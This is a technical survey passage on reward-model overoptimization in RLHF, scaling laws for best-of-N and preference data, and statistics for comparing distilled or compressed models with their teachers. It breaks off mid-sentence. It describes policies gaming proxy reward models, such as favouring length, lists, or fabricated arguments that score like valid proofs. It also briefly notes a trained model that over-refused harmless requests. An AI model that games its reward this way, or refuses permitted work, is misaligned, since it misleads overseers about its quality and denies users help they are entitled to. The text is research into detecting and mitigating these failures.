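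*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a more serious failure in agents that carry out long tasks and rarely succeed. Their training included a small extra reward for accurate predictions. When every attempt in a group failed, only that reward differed among them, and the division magnified the differences until they dominated the update. Training collapsed with the division, but the damage was mild when the researchers only subtracted the average.

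Rescaling also doesn't keep a policy from settling for mediocre answers. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a small language model to follow two rules at once. One such rule was to start the response with a verb. When they gave half credit for each rule, the model sometimes learned only the one it already followed more often. Giving credit only for following both rules could lead it to learn both. If the model followed the two rules about equally often at the start, either scheme tended to work. In some other cases, half credit worked and all-or-nothing credit failed, so the better reward depended on what the model could already do.

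## How far can a policy be optimized before the reward model misleads it?

The reward model's score and true quality usually rise together at first. Overoptimization begins when the score keeps rising but quality falls. Developers would like to stop when quality peaks, but finding that point with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons at every stage of training.

### The gold-reward experiment

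Researchers avoid this cost by using a large gold reward model in place of people. They train a smaller proxy reward model on the gold model's labels. They then optimize a policy against the proxy and track the gold model's score for the policy through its whole rise and fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table lists the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked from increasingly large samples.

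| Samples | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored a bad answer above the right one once there were enough bad answers to choose from. The gold model was also wrong, scoring the pothole slightly above the sponge.

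Single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score is approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d).$$

The first term in each formula is the initial gain, and the second is the loss that grows with distance. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 6.25 nats and return to its starting level at 25 nats. The team chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 completions (about 6 nats), and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

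Larger proxies did less damage at a given distance from the initial policy. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Repeating 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but using 8,000 different ones helped a lot. With a KL penalty, training stopped closer to the initial policy, but the gold score at any given distance didn't improve, so the penalty worked like ending training early. The team cautions that this result may depend on their training settings.

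Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall with human judges. Optimizing their summarization policy improved the summaries at first, but with much more optimization, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

### Why the score and the quality separate

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen, two of which matter most here. The milder one is selection of lucky errors. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both Gaussian with mean zero. Among completions with proxy score s, the average gold score is then

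$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid \text{proxy}=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises by only half as much as the proxy score. Because it still rises, this kind of noise can't explain a decline in the gold score.

The decline happens only if the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute such errors to the reward model compressing many qualities into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can then get the same score, and optimization favors whichever is easier to produce. A student that copies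 a flawed teacher too closely can fail in a similar way.

### The KL divergence of best-of-N

Researchers rarely measure how far best-of-N moves from the reference policy. They calculate it:

$$\mathrm{KL}_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The derivation starts by assigning each completion a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference policy's completions that score below it. A single sample's rank is uniformly distributed. The highest of N ranks has density N·u^(N−1), so the divergence is the average of log N + (N−1) log u over that density. The average of log u is −1/N, which gives the formula. For N = 8,192, the divergence is 9.01 − 1.00, or about 8.0 nats.

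The derivation assumes that the same completion almost never appears twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a policy answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. If no completion has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ. With N at 8,192 and δ at one in a billion, that limit is 0.13 nats. The formula is therefore safe to use for long, varied answers but not for short ones.

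Two policies with the same KL divergence may also differ in how much they have been optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached the same proxy score as best-of-N at a much higher KL divergence, partly because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold scores against proxy scores rather than against KL divergence.

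### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

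Letting the policy move further from its starting point doesn't help if there are too few comparisons to guide it, and adding comparisons doesn't help if the policy has to stay close to that point. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

In their theoretical model, every possible completion has an independent gold reward drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Each completion is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The optimized policy may use the comparisons in any way at all, so the resulting limit applies to every possible reward model:

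$$\text{gain} \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof has two halves, one for each quantity. For the KL half, let R be the reward of the completion a policy picks, and let t be any positive number. Under the reference policy, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²s²/2), because the choice has nothing to do with the rewards. A standard inequality bounds the average of any function f under one distribution by the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the second. Taking f = t(R − μ) gives

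$$t\cdot\text{gain} \;\le\; K + \frac{t^2 s^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/s, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, leaves a gain of at most s√(2K).

For the data half, M comparisons involve at most 2M different completions. They contain no information about any other completion, so every other completion still has expected reward μ. Even with the exact reward of every compared completion, a policy could do no better than pick the best suitable one, and on average at most 2pM of them are suitable. The expected maximum of m Gaussian draws exceeds their mean by at most s√(2 log m). Here, the same exponential argument gives a bound of s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where the 1 allows for picking a completion outside the data.

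A simple procedure comes close to this limit. It compares every pair among about √(2M) completions, which reveals their full ranking. It then draws about e^K of the suitable ones at random and picks the highest-ranked. Since log √(2M) is about half of log M, the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about √2 when M and K are large. The result still holds with noisy labels if the procedure ranks completions by the share of comparisons they win.

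The theorem limits how much optimization can raise the gold reward, but it doesn't imply that more optimization will lower it. In the near-optimal construction, a completion's proxy score is its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimizing harder against the proxy can't lower the expected gold reward. This isn't guaranteed when the proxy is a trained neural network.

### Testing the law

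Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from the Arena 140K data, sampled 600 completions for each from a 4-billion-parameter chatbot, and had the gold model label 300 pairs per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then scored 8,192 completions for each of 128 new prompts, and they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192.

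They also tested exponential tilting, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty without training, by reweighting all 8,192 completions by their proxy scores. In another test, they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by the gold scores, which changed 33.6 percent of the labels.

For each setting, the team fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to ten proxies. The table gives R², the share of variation each curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

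| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √log M from log M much less well. For the smallest proxy, the difference between these two was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. With exact labels, the tests favored √log M for both larger proxies.

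Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M only from 2.53 to 3.55. To gain as much again, a developer would need about 1.2 billion comparisons if the √log M curve is right, or about 150 million if the log M curve is right. Either way, collecting more comparisons of the same kind soon becomes a very expensive way to improve a policy.

The fit is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory behind it. In the theory, a comparison gives information only about the completions in it. Taken literally, the theory would predict no gain on the test completions, which were all answers to new prompts. Real reward models generalize from similar answers, which the theory represents only crudely through p. The theory also assumes Gaussian rewards, but on all four prompts that the team examined, the gold scores had a longer tail of bad answers than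 of good ones.

The experiments also leave the "smaller of the two" part of the law largely untested. If p were 1, log M would pass 8.0 at about 3,000 comparisons, and beyond that the experiment's KL limit, not the data, should cap the gain. Nobody knows the right value of p, so the experiment can't locate this crossover. The team also enlarged the datasets by increasing the number of prompts from two to 1,000, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. They found each peak using gold scores, which a developer working with human preferences wouldn't have.

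### Training the policy instead of selecting answers

Best-of-N and tilting only choose among completions that the reference policy already writes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) instead trained policies to write stories. Each policy repeatedly wrote two stories per prompt, a proxy judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy on that choice. The gold model, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, matched held-out votes 79 percent of the time.

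Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak gold ratings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which implies a win rate of about 67 percent. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

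Policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with other judges. In one comparison, stopping at the right time mattered more than tuning the judge. A policy trained with a tuned 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501, below the 542 that another policy had reached by the same step with an untuned version of the judge.

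Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. The effect of policy size is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. With Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. These results are hard to compare because one study measured KL divergence and the other counted steps, and a larger policy may move further in each step.

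These gold ratings are a questionable guide to good writing. In one of the highly rated runs, 94 percent of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. A different, much larger language model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the policies trained with immediate judges in 42 of them, which is no better than chance. A gold experiment can't detect flaws that the gold model shares with the proxy, or labels that never matched what people wanted.

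### What ensembles fix

Several reward models with different errors should be harder for a policy to exploit than one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose four proxies score an answer at about 1.0 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 3.0, while all five score another answer at 1.2. The first answer has the higher mean, at 1.4, but the second ranks higher by the minimum score or by the mean minus half the variance, which is about 1.1 for the first answer and 1.2 for the second.

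The researchers reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-N and up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimization, but the plain mean did. All three methods improved the final gold score by up to about 75 percent over a single proxy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods still overoptimized somewhat unless the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gain.

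*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results with human preference data. It compares ensembles of reward models that share the same pretraining with ensembles whose members are pretrained separately, which takes far more compute. In best-of-N summarization, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3 percent with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90 percent with a separately pretrained one.

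Even the separately pretrained ensembles shared some mistakes. About 8 percent of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leave less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores didn't prevent them.

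Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors matter. If J reward models have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores leaves this fraction of a single model's error variance:

$$\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho.$$

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, 60 percent of the variance remains. With infinitely many, 50 percent remains, which is no better than two independent models. Afrin and Shihab also prove an upper bound on the expected overestimate of the selected answer. The bound is proportional to the square root of the product of the remaining variance and log N, where N is the number of sampled answers. Using five such models therefore lowers the bound by only 23 percent, while going from 10 samples to 10,000 doubles it.

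Developers also cannot detect shared errors by looking for disagreement. If every model overrates lists by one point, their scores are the same as they would be if lists were one point better. Developers need outside evidence to tell the two cases apart, such as fresh human judgments or a program that checks answers.

### What fresh comparisons fix

Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest completions supplies some of that evidence where the policy has moved. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy each time, its final gold score will be b′d log k higher than after a single round. A second round would add 0.69 b′d, and a fourth only 0.29 b′d. The prediction assumes that every new proxy is as good as the first and that distances add up across rounds.

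Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and small proxy reward models. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. After the first round, gold scores became negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth, they stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, as the prediction would suggest, and some overoptimization remained.

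Training each new proxy on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size. This may be mostly because it used more data, four times as much by the fourth round. Averaging the old and new proxies worked less well than pooling their data, although combining proxies worked better with larger ones.

Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was the most reliable option, even though it discarded the previous round's progress. If training continued from a policy that had already overoptimized, the policy often couldn't recover, even with a better reward model. Its completions had become less varied, so the new reward model had fewer good alternatives to reinforce. Some methods update the reward model throughout training instead of in rounds, but new labels from the same source can't correct that source's systematic errors.

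## How is the gap between a trained model and its teacher measured?

A policy's reward-model score can keep rising while its answers get worse, so researchers also compare the policy with something fixed, often its teacher. They can compare quality (whether the policy is as good as the teacher) or likeness (whether it behaves the same way). *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls measures of quality "capability metrics" and measures of likeness "distance metrics". *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) makes much the same distinction between "generalization" and "fidelity".

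In the table, sᵢ and tᵢ are the student's and teacher's scores on prompt i, n is the number of prompts, S and T are the two models' distributions over completions to a prompt, and r is a reward model.

| Measure | Formula | What it needs | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality** | | | |
| Difference in accuracy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-t_i)$, scores 0 or 1 | Questions with checkable answers | Which questions each model gets right |
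| Difference in mean judge score | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-t_i)$, judge's marks | A judge who uses the scale consistently | Differences too fine for the scale |
| Win rate | $(\text{wins}+\frac{1}{2}\text{ties})/n$ | A judge who reads both answers | How much better the winner is |
| Difference in reward-model score | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i^S)-r(x_i,y_i^T)\big)$ | A reward model that played no part in the training | Anything the reward model can't detect |
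| **Likeness** | | | |
| Forward KL | $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T}\big[\log \frac{T(y)}{S(y)}\big]$ | Both models' probabilities for the teacher's text | Most of what only the student writes |
| Reverse KL | $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\big[\log \frac{S(y)}{T(y)}\big]$ | Both models' probabilities for the student's text | Most of what only the teacher writes |
| Agreement | Share of prompts with the same answer | Short answers that either match or don't | Whether the shared answer is right |

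### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Suppose a teacher and two students answer ten questions. The teacher gets questions 9 and 10 wrong. Student A gets 1 and 2 wrong. Student B gets 8, 9 and 10 wrong, and gives the same wrong answers as the teacher on 9 and 10.

| | Accuracy | Gap to the teacher | Agreement with the teacher | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 80% | 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
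| Student B | 70% | −10 points | 90% | 0.74 |

Student A has no quality gap, yet it answers four questions in ten differently from the teacher. Student B is less accurate but much more like the teacher. A developer who wants to replace the teacher without users noticing might choose B, but A is the better choice for anyone who mainly wants correct answers.

Agreement is hard to interpret alone because it depends on accuracy. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 percent. The 55 and 95 percent models can agree on at most 60 percent of questions, while the 75 and 95 percent models must agree on at least 70 percent. To separate imitation from general competence, the team also trained a student on an unrelated teacher. If that student agrees with the original teacher as often as the original student does, the agreement comes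 from both models being good at the task.

Error consistency, the last column, corrects for accuracy with a formula:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_S a_T + (1-a_S)(1-a_T).$$

c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if two models with accuracies a_S and a_T made their mistakes independently. For student A, c_exp is 0.68 and c_obs is 0.60, so A's mistakes overlap with the teacher's less than they would if they were independent.

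Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores confidence. If one model favors option 1 by 51 to 49 and another favors option 2 by the same margin, their top answers differ although their probabilities are nearly identical. Their alternative measure, CAPA, uses the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer, and corrects for chance agreement.

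Cases like student A are common in practice. Dutta and colleagues studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The original model corresponds to the teacher and the compressed copy to the student. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flips roughly cancel because a model usually has lower confidence in its wrong answers, so they change more easily. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong answers changed.

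*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 such comparisons from public records. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those 145. A likeness gap can also reveal a loss of quality that a test misses. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips held worse conversations, as judged by GPT-4, even when their test accuracy had barely changed.

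Students trained to imitate a teacher don't always score higher when they agree with it more. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. On all six of their math tests, students that agreed more with the teacher tended to score lower, though only two of the six correlations were statistically significant. But *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that when training data are scarce, students that agree more with their teachers make larger gains.

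### Judge scores, win rates and reward scores

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so a judge has to assess the answers. The judge can mark each answer separately or choose between the student's and the teacher's, and these methods may favor different models. Suppose a student gets 8 out of 10 on eight prompts and 1 out of 10 on two, while its teacher gets 7 on all ten. The student wins 80 percent of the comparisons, but its average mark is 6.6 against the teacher's 7.0. Readers can't tell from the win rate how bad the two failures are, or from the averages how often the student is better.

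Reward-model scores can produce the same conflict. Both answers are to the same prompt, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the prompt's arbitrary offset. Averaging the differences gives a gap in reward points. Converting each difference into a probability with the logistic function and then averaging gives a predicted win rate, which a few extreme scores affect much less.

The win rate depends on how ties are counted. If each tie counts as half a win, a model with 190 wins, 100 ties and 210 losses has a win rate of 48 percent, and so does a model with 90 wins, 300 ties and 110 losses. Dropping the ties changes the win rates to 47.5 and 45 percent. A report should therefore give the number of wins, ties and losses.

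### What "on a par with the teacher" can mean

Suppose a student wins 48 percent of 500 comparisons with its teacher, with no ties. The Bradley–Terry model converts this win rate W into a score difference:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{W}{1-W} = \log\frac{0.48}{0.52} = -0.08.$$

That is about 14 Elo points in the teacher's favor. The 500 prompts are only a sample of those the developer cares about, so another 500 would give a somewhat different result. The standard formulas, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for tests of language models, give

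$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}} = 0.022, \qquad W \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE} = 43.6\% \text{ to } 52.4\%.$$

In Bradley–Terry terms, the interval runs from −0.26 to 0.10. (With 100 ties counted as half wins, the scores vary less, and the interval for the win rate narrows to 44.1 to 51.9 percent.)

The interval includes 50 percent, so the developer can truthfully report no significant difference from the teacher. But the data are also compatible with a student that loses 56 percent of the time. A smaller test makes it easier to claim parity. With only 50 prompts, even a win rate of 37 percent wouldn't differ significantly from 50 percent.

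A stronger claim, that the two models are equivalent, requires the developer to choose in advance a margin for how much they can differ. The usual equivalence test passes if the whole 90 percent confidence interval falls inside that margin. Here the interval is 44.3 to 51.7 percent, so the student fails with a margin of five points and passes with six. If the two models were equal, about 860 prompts would give an 80 percent chance of passing with a five-point margin. If the student's true win rate were 48 percent, the same chance would require about 1,700 prompts.

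Some researchers do set margins. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used a margin of five points on 635 test items and found one system equivalent to GPT-5.2. The system was equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only at a margin of seven points, which the researchers called "near-parity". Margins also work for average marks. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), the interval for the difference between a small model and GPT-4o mini was 0.002 to 0.229 points on a five-point scale. One model was probably a little better, but by less than the 0.25 points the researchers had decided would matter.

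Such margins are rare in reports on compressed models. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. In one of Singh's own experiments, the scores of two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 math questions, while 17.7 percent of the individual results differed. Singh calculates that a margin of two points would require 2,730 questions for an 80 percent chance of passing, but that formula allows for failure on only one side of the margin. Allowing for both sides raises the requirement to about 3,780.

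To compare accuracy, Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. If a student and teacher each score 80 percent on 1,000 questions, and exactly one of them is right on 10 percent of the questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is plus or minus 2.0 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give plus or minus 3.5 points. A given test measures the gap more precisely when the models get more of the same questions right and wrong.

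Related questions make a test's result less certain. Some tests ask several questions about one passage or translate the same question into many languages, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would. Miller found that accounting for this could triple the standard error. None of these intervals accounts for errors by the judge, which can remain however many prompts the test has.

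### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Agreement doesn't work for long answers because two essays almost never match word for word. KL divergence instead compares the probabilities the two models assign to the same text. Forward KL averages over the teacher's text and is large when the student rarely writes something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL averages over the student's text and is large when the student often writes something the teacher rarely writes. The penalty in the RLHF objective is a reverse KL, with the reference policy in the teacher's place.

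Suppose a teacher writes a good short answer 49.5 percent of the time, a good long answer 49.5 percent of the time, and nonsense 1 percent of the time. One student nearly always writes the short answer. Another writes both good answers but also a lot of nonsense.

| | Short | Long | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
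| Broad student | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

The broad student is much closer to the teacher by forward KL, but the narrow student is closer by reverse KL. Someone reading one answer at a time would probably prefer the narrow student, which writes nonsense no more often than the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the same trade-off with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can have only one. Minimizing forward KL spreads the student across both peaks and the gap between them, while minimizing reverse KL concentrates it on one peak.

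The divergence for a whole completion is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the sampled text. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) note in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* that estimating it this way takes little compute. Longer answers tend to have a larger total, so a report should state whether a figure is per token or per completion.

Developers who use a teacher through a paid service often can't obtain its probabilities, but they can still use its text to measure how low a probability the student model assigns to it. On average, this equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, a measure of how varied its writing is. The entropy is the same for every student, so developers can use the measurement to rank students by forward KL, but not to find the size of the gap.

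A figure in nats is also hard to translate into changes in behavior. Total variation, the last column, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals. The share of positions at which the most probable next token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The number of changes also scaled with the square root of the KL, but by a factor that varied fourfold between models and collections of text. A KL of 0.02 may therefore mean many more changed tokens on one set of prompts than on another.

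### The share of the gap closed

A student that scores 72 percent may be a success or a disappointment, depending on where it started and how well it could have done. Researchers often combine these into the share of the gap closed:

$$C = \frac{S-B}{R-B}.$$

In this formula, S is the student's score, B is the baseline, usually the same model before training, and R is the score of a chosen reference. A share of 0 means no improvement, 1 means the student has reached the reference, and a student that beats the reference scores above 1. The choice of reference can change the result completely. With a baseline of 60 and a student at 72:

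| Reference | Reference score | Share closed | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 80 | 60% | How much of the teacher's advantage did the student gain? |
| The same model trained on ground truth | 75 | 80% | How much was lost by using the teacher's labels? |
| A perfect score | 100 | 30% | How much of the possible improvement remains? |

When the teacher is weaker than the student, researchers use the student model trained on ground truth as the reference. The performance gap recovered is the share of the gap between the teacher and this reference that the student closes when trained by the teacher. A perfect test score can also serve as the reference. It requires no teacher or further training, but it may be unreachable if some of the test's answers are wrong.

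*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) uses a perfect score as the reference instead of a teacher's score. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small language models. The rules banned learning from a stronger model, so there was no stronger teacher to compare with. The paper reports "safety headroom closed", which Anthropic also calls the percentage of the safety gap closed. For each benchmark, this is the formula above with R set to 1, the highest possible score.

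The team combined three to five benchmarks for each problem using a geometric mean. Shares of 80, 80 and 10 percent have an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent, so a method can't score well if it neglects one benchmark. The best methods closed from 26 percent of the headroom for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking. These figures are probably somewhat high because each is the best of many noisy results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for their comparison with human researchers.

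In another experiment, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The released version had closed 72 percent, so the agent would have closed about 90 percent of the gap if the released model were the reference.

The measured gap also depends on the baseline. In tests on sycophancy, plain fine-tuning closed 4.5 percent of the headroom, adding a KL term to the training objective raised this to 18.7 percent, and allowing any method raised it to 26.4 percent. The KL version therefore achieved 71 percent of the unrestricted gain measured from the untrained model, but 65 percent measured from plain fine-tuning.

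### Why the share becomes unstable

The formula divides by R − B, so it behaves badly when the baseline and reference are close. Small changes in the three scores change the share by

$$dC = \frac{dS - C\,dR - (1-C)\,dB}{R-B}.$$

If the errors in the three scores are independent, the standard error of the share is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(C) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + C^2\sigma_R^2 + (1-C)^2\sigma_B^2}}{|R-B|}.$$

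Suppose each score has a standard error of 1.5 points and the student is halfway from the baseline to the reference. If the baseline and reference are 20 points apart, the share is 50 percent, give or take 18 percentage points. If they are two points apart, the share is 50 percent, give or take 180 percentage points. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because about one time in six the reference would score below the baseline by chance, making the denominator negative.

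Averaging the share of the gap closed over several tasks can let one task with a small gap dominate. If a student improves from 60 to 70 on a task where the teacher scores 80, it closes 50 percent of the gap. If it improves from 79 to 82 on another task with the same teacher score, it closes 300 percent. The average is 175 percent, but dividing the total improvement by the total gap gives 62 percent. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9, so the denominator was always more than 0.1. When the reference is a teacher, developers can't guarantee a minimum gap, so they should report the student's scores before and after training and the teacher's score alongside the share.

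### Finding where the gap lies

Suppose half of the 500 prompts in the earlier example are easy and half are hard. The student might win 58 percent of the easy comparisons and 38 percent of the hard ones, with confidence intervals of 52 to 64 percent and 32 to 44 percent. The student is then clearly better than the teacher on the easy half and worse on the hard half. The overall win rate is still 48 percent, so describing the student as "on a par" with the teacher would be wrong for both halves.

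Results by task show whether a student has gained a broad ability or a few narrow ones. Chen and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reduce ten problems at once. It scored 21.6 percent overall, but 53.7 percent for sexual content and only 9.4 percent for harmful uplift, meaning help with dangerous activities. Another version scored 48.0 percent overall, but the team rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests, a problem they could see only because they measured refusals separately.

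Developers should define difficulty without using either model's results. If hard questions are the ones the teacher got wrong, the teacher's accuracy on them is zero by definition, and any student will look at least as good. Human ratings or the failure rate of several other models avoid this problem. Likeness gaps also vary with difficulty. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, one 4-bit compression scheme flipped 8 to 16 percent of answers on MMLU, a fairly hard exam, but only 3 to 6 percent on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning.

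To account for length, developers can report both models' average word counts and the win rate among pairs of similar length, because a model may win partly by writing more, as Stiennon and colleagues' policies did. Grouping prompts by required answer length also helps, because a student may match its teacher over a paragraph but become less coherent over several pages.

Every split leaves fewer prompts in each group and adds another chance of a false alarm. If a student is equal to its teacher in each of 20 independent categories, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one category will show a significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this added risk of false alarms across every comparison a developer runs, including any the developer might have preferred to leave out.

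## Can the comparison with the teacher be trusted?

A confidence interval for a win rate doesn't account for the judge's mistakes or for test answers that leaked into the models' training data. Either problem can make a student look closer to its teacher than it is.

### How judge errors change the result

Suppose careful readers would prefer the student's answer to the teacher's on 70 percent of prompts, and a judge picks the better answer 75 percent of the time, whichever model wrote it. The student gets credit for the wins that the judge recognizes and for the losses that it mistakes for wins:

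$$0.70\times 0.75 + 0.30\times 0.25 = 0.525+0.075 = 0.60.$$

More generally, a judge with accuracy a turns a true win rate W into

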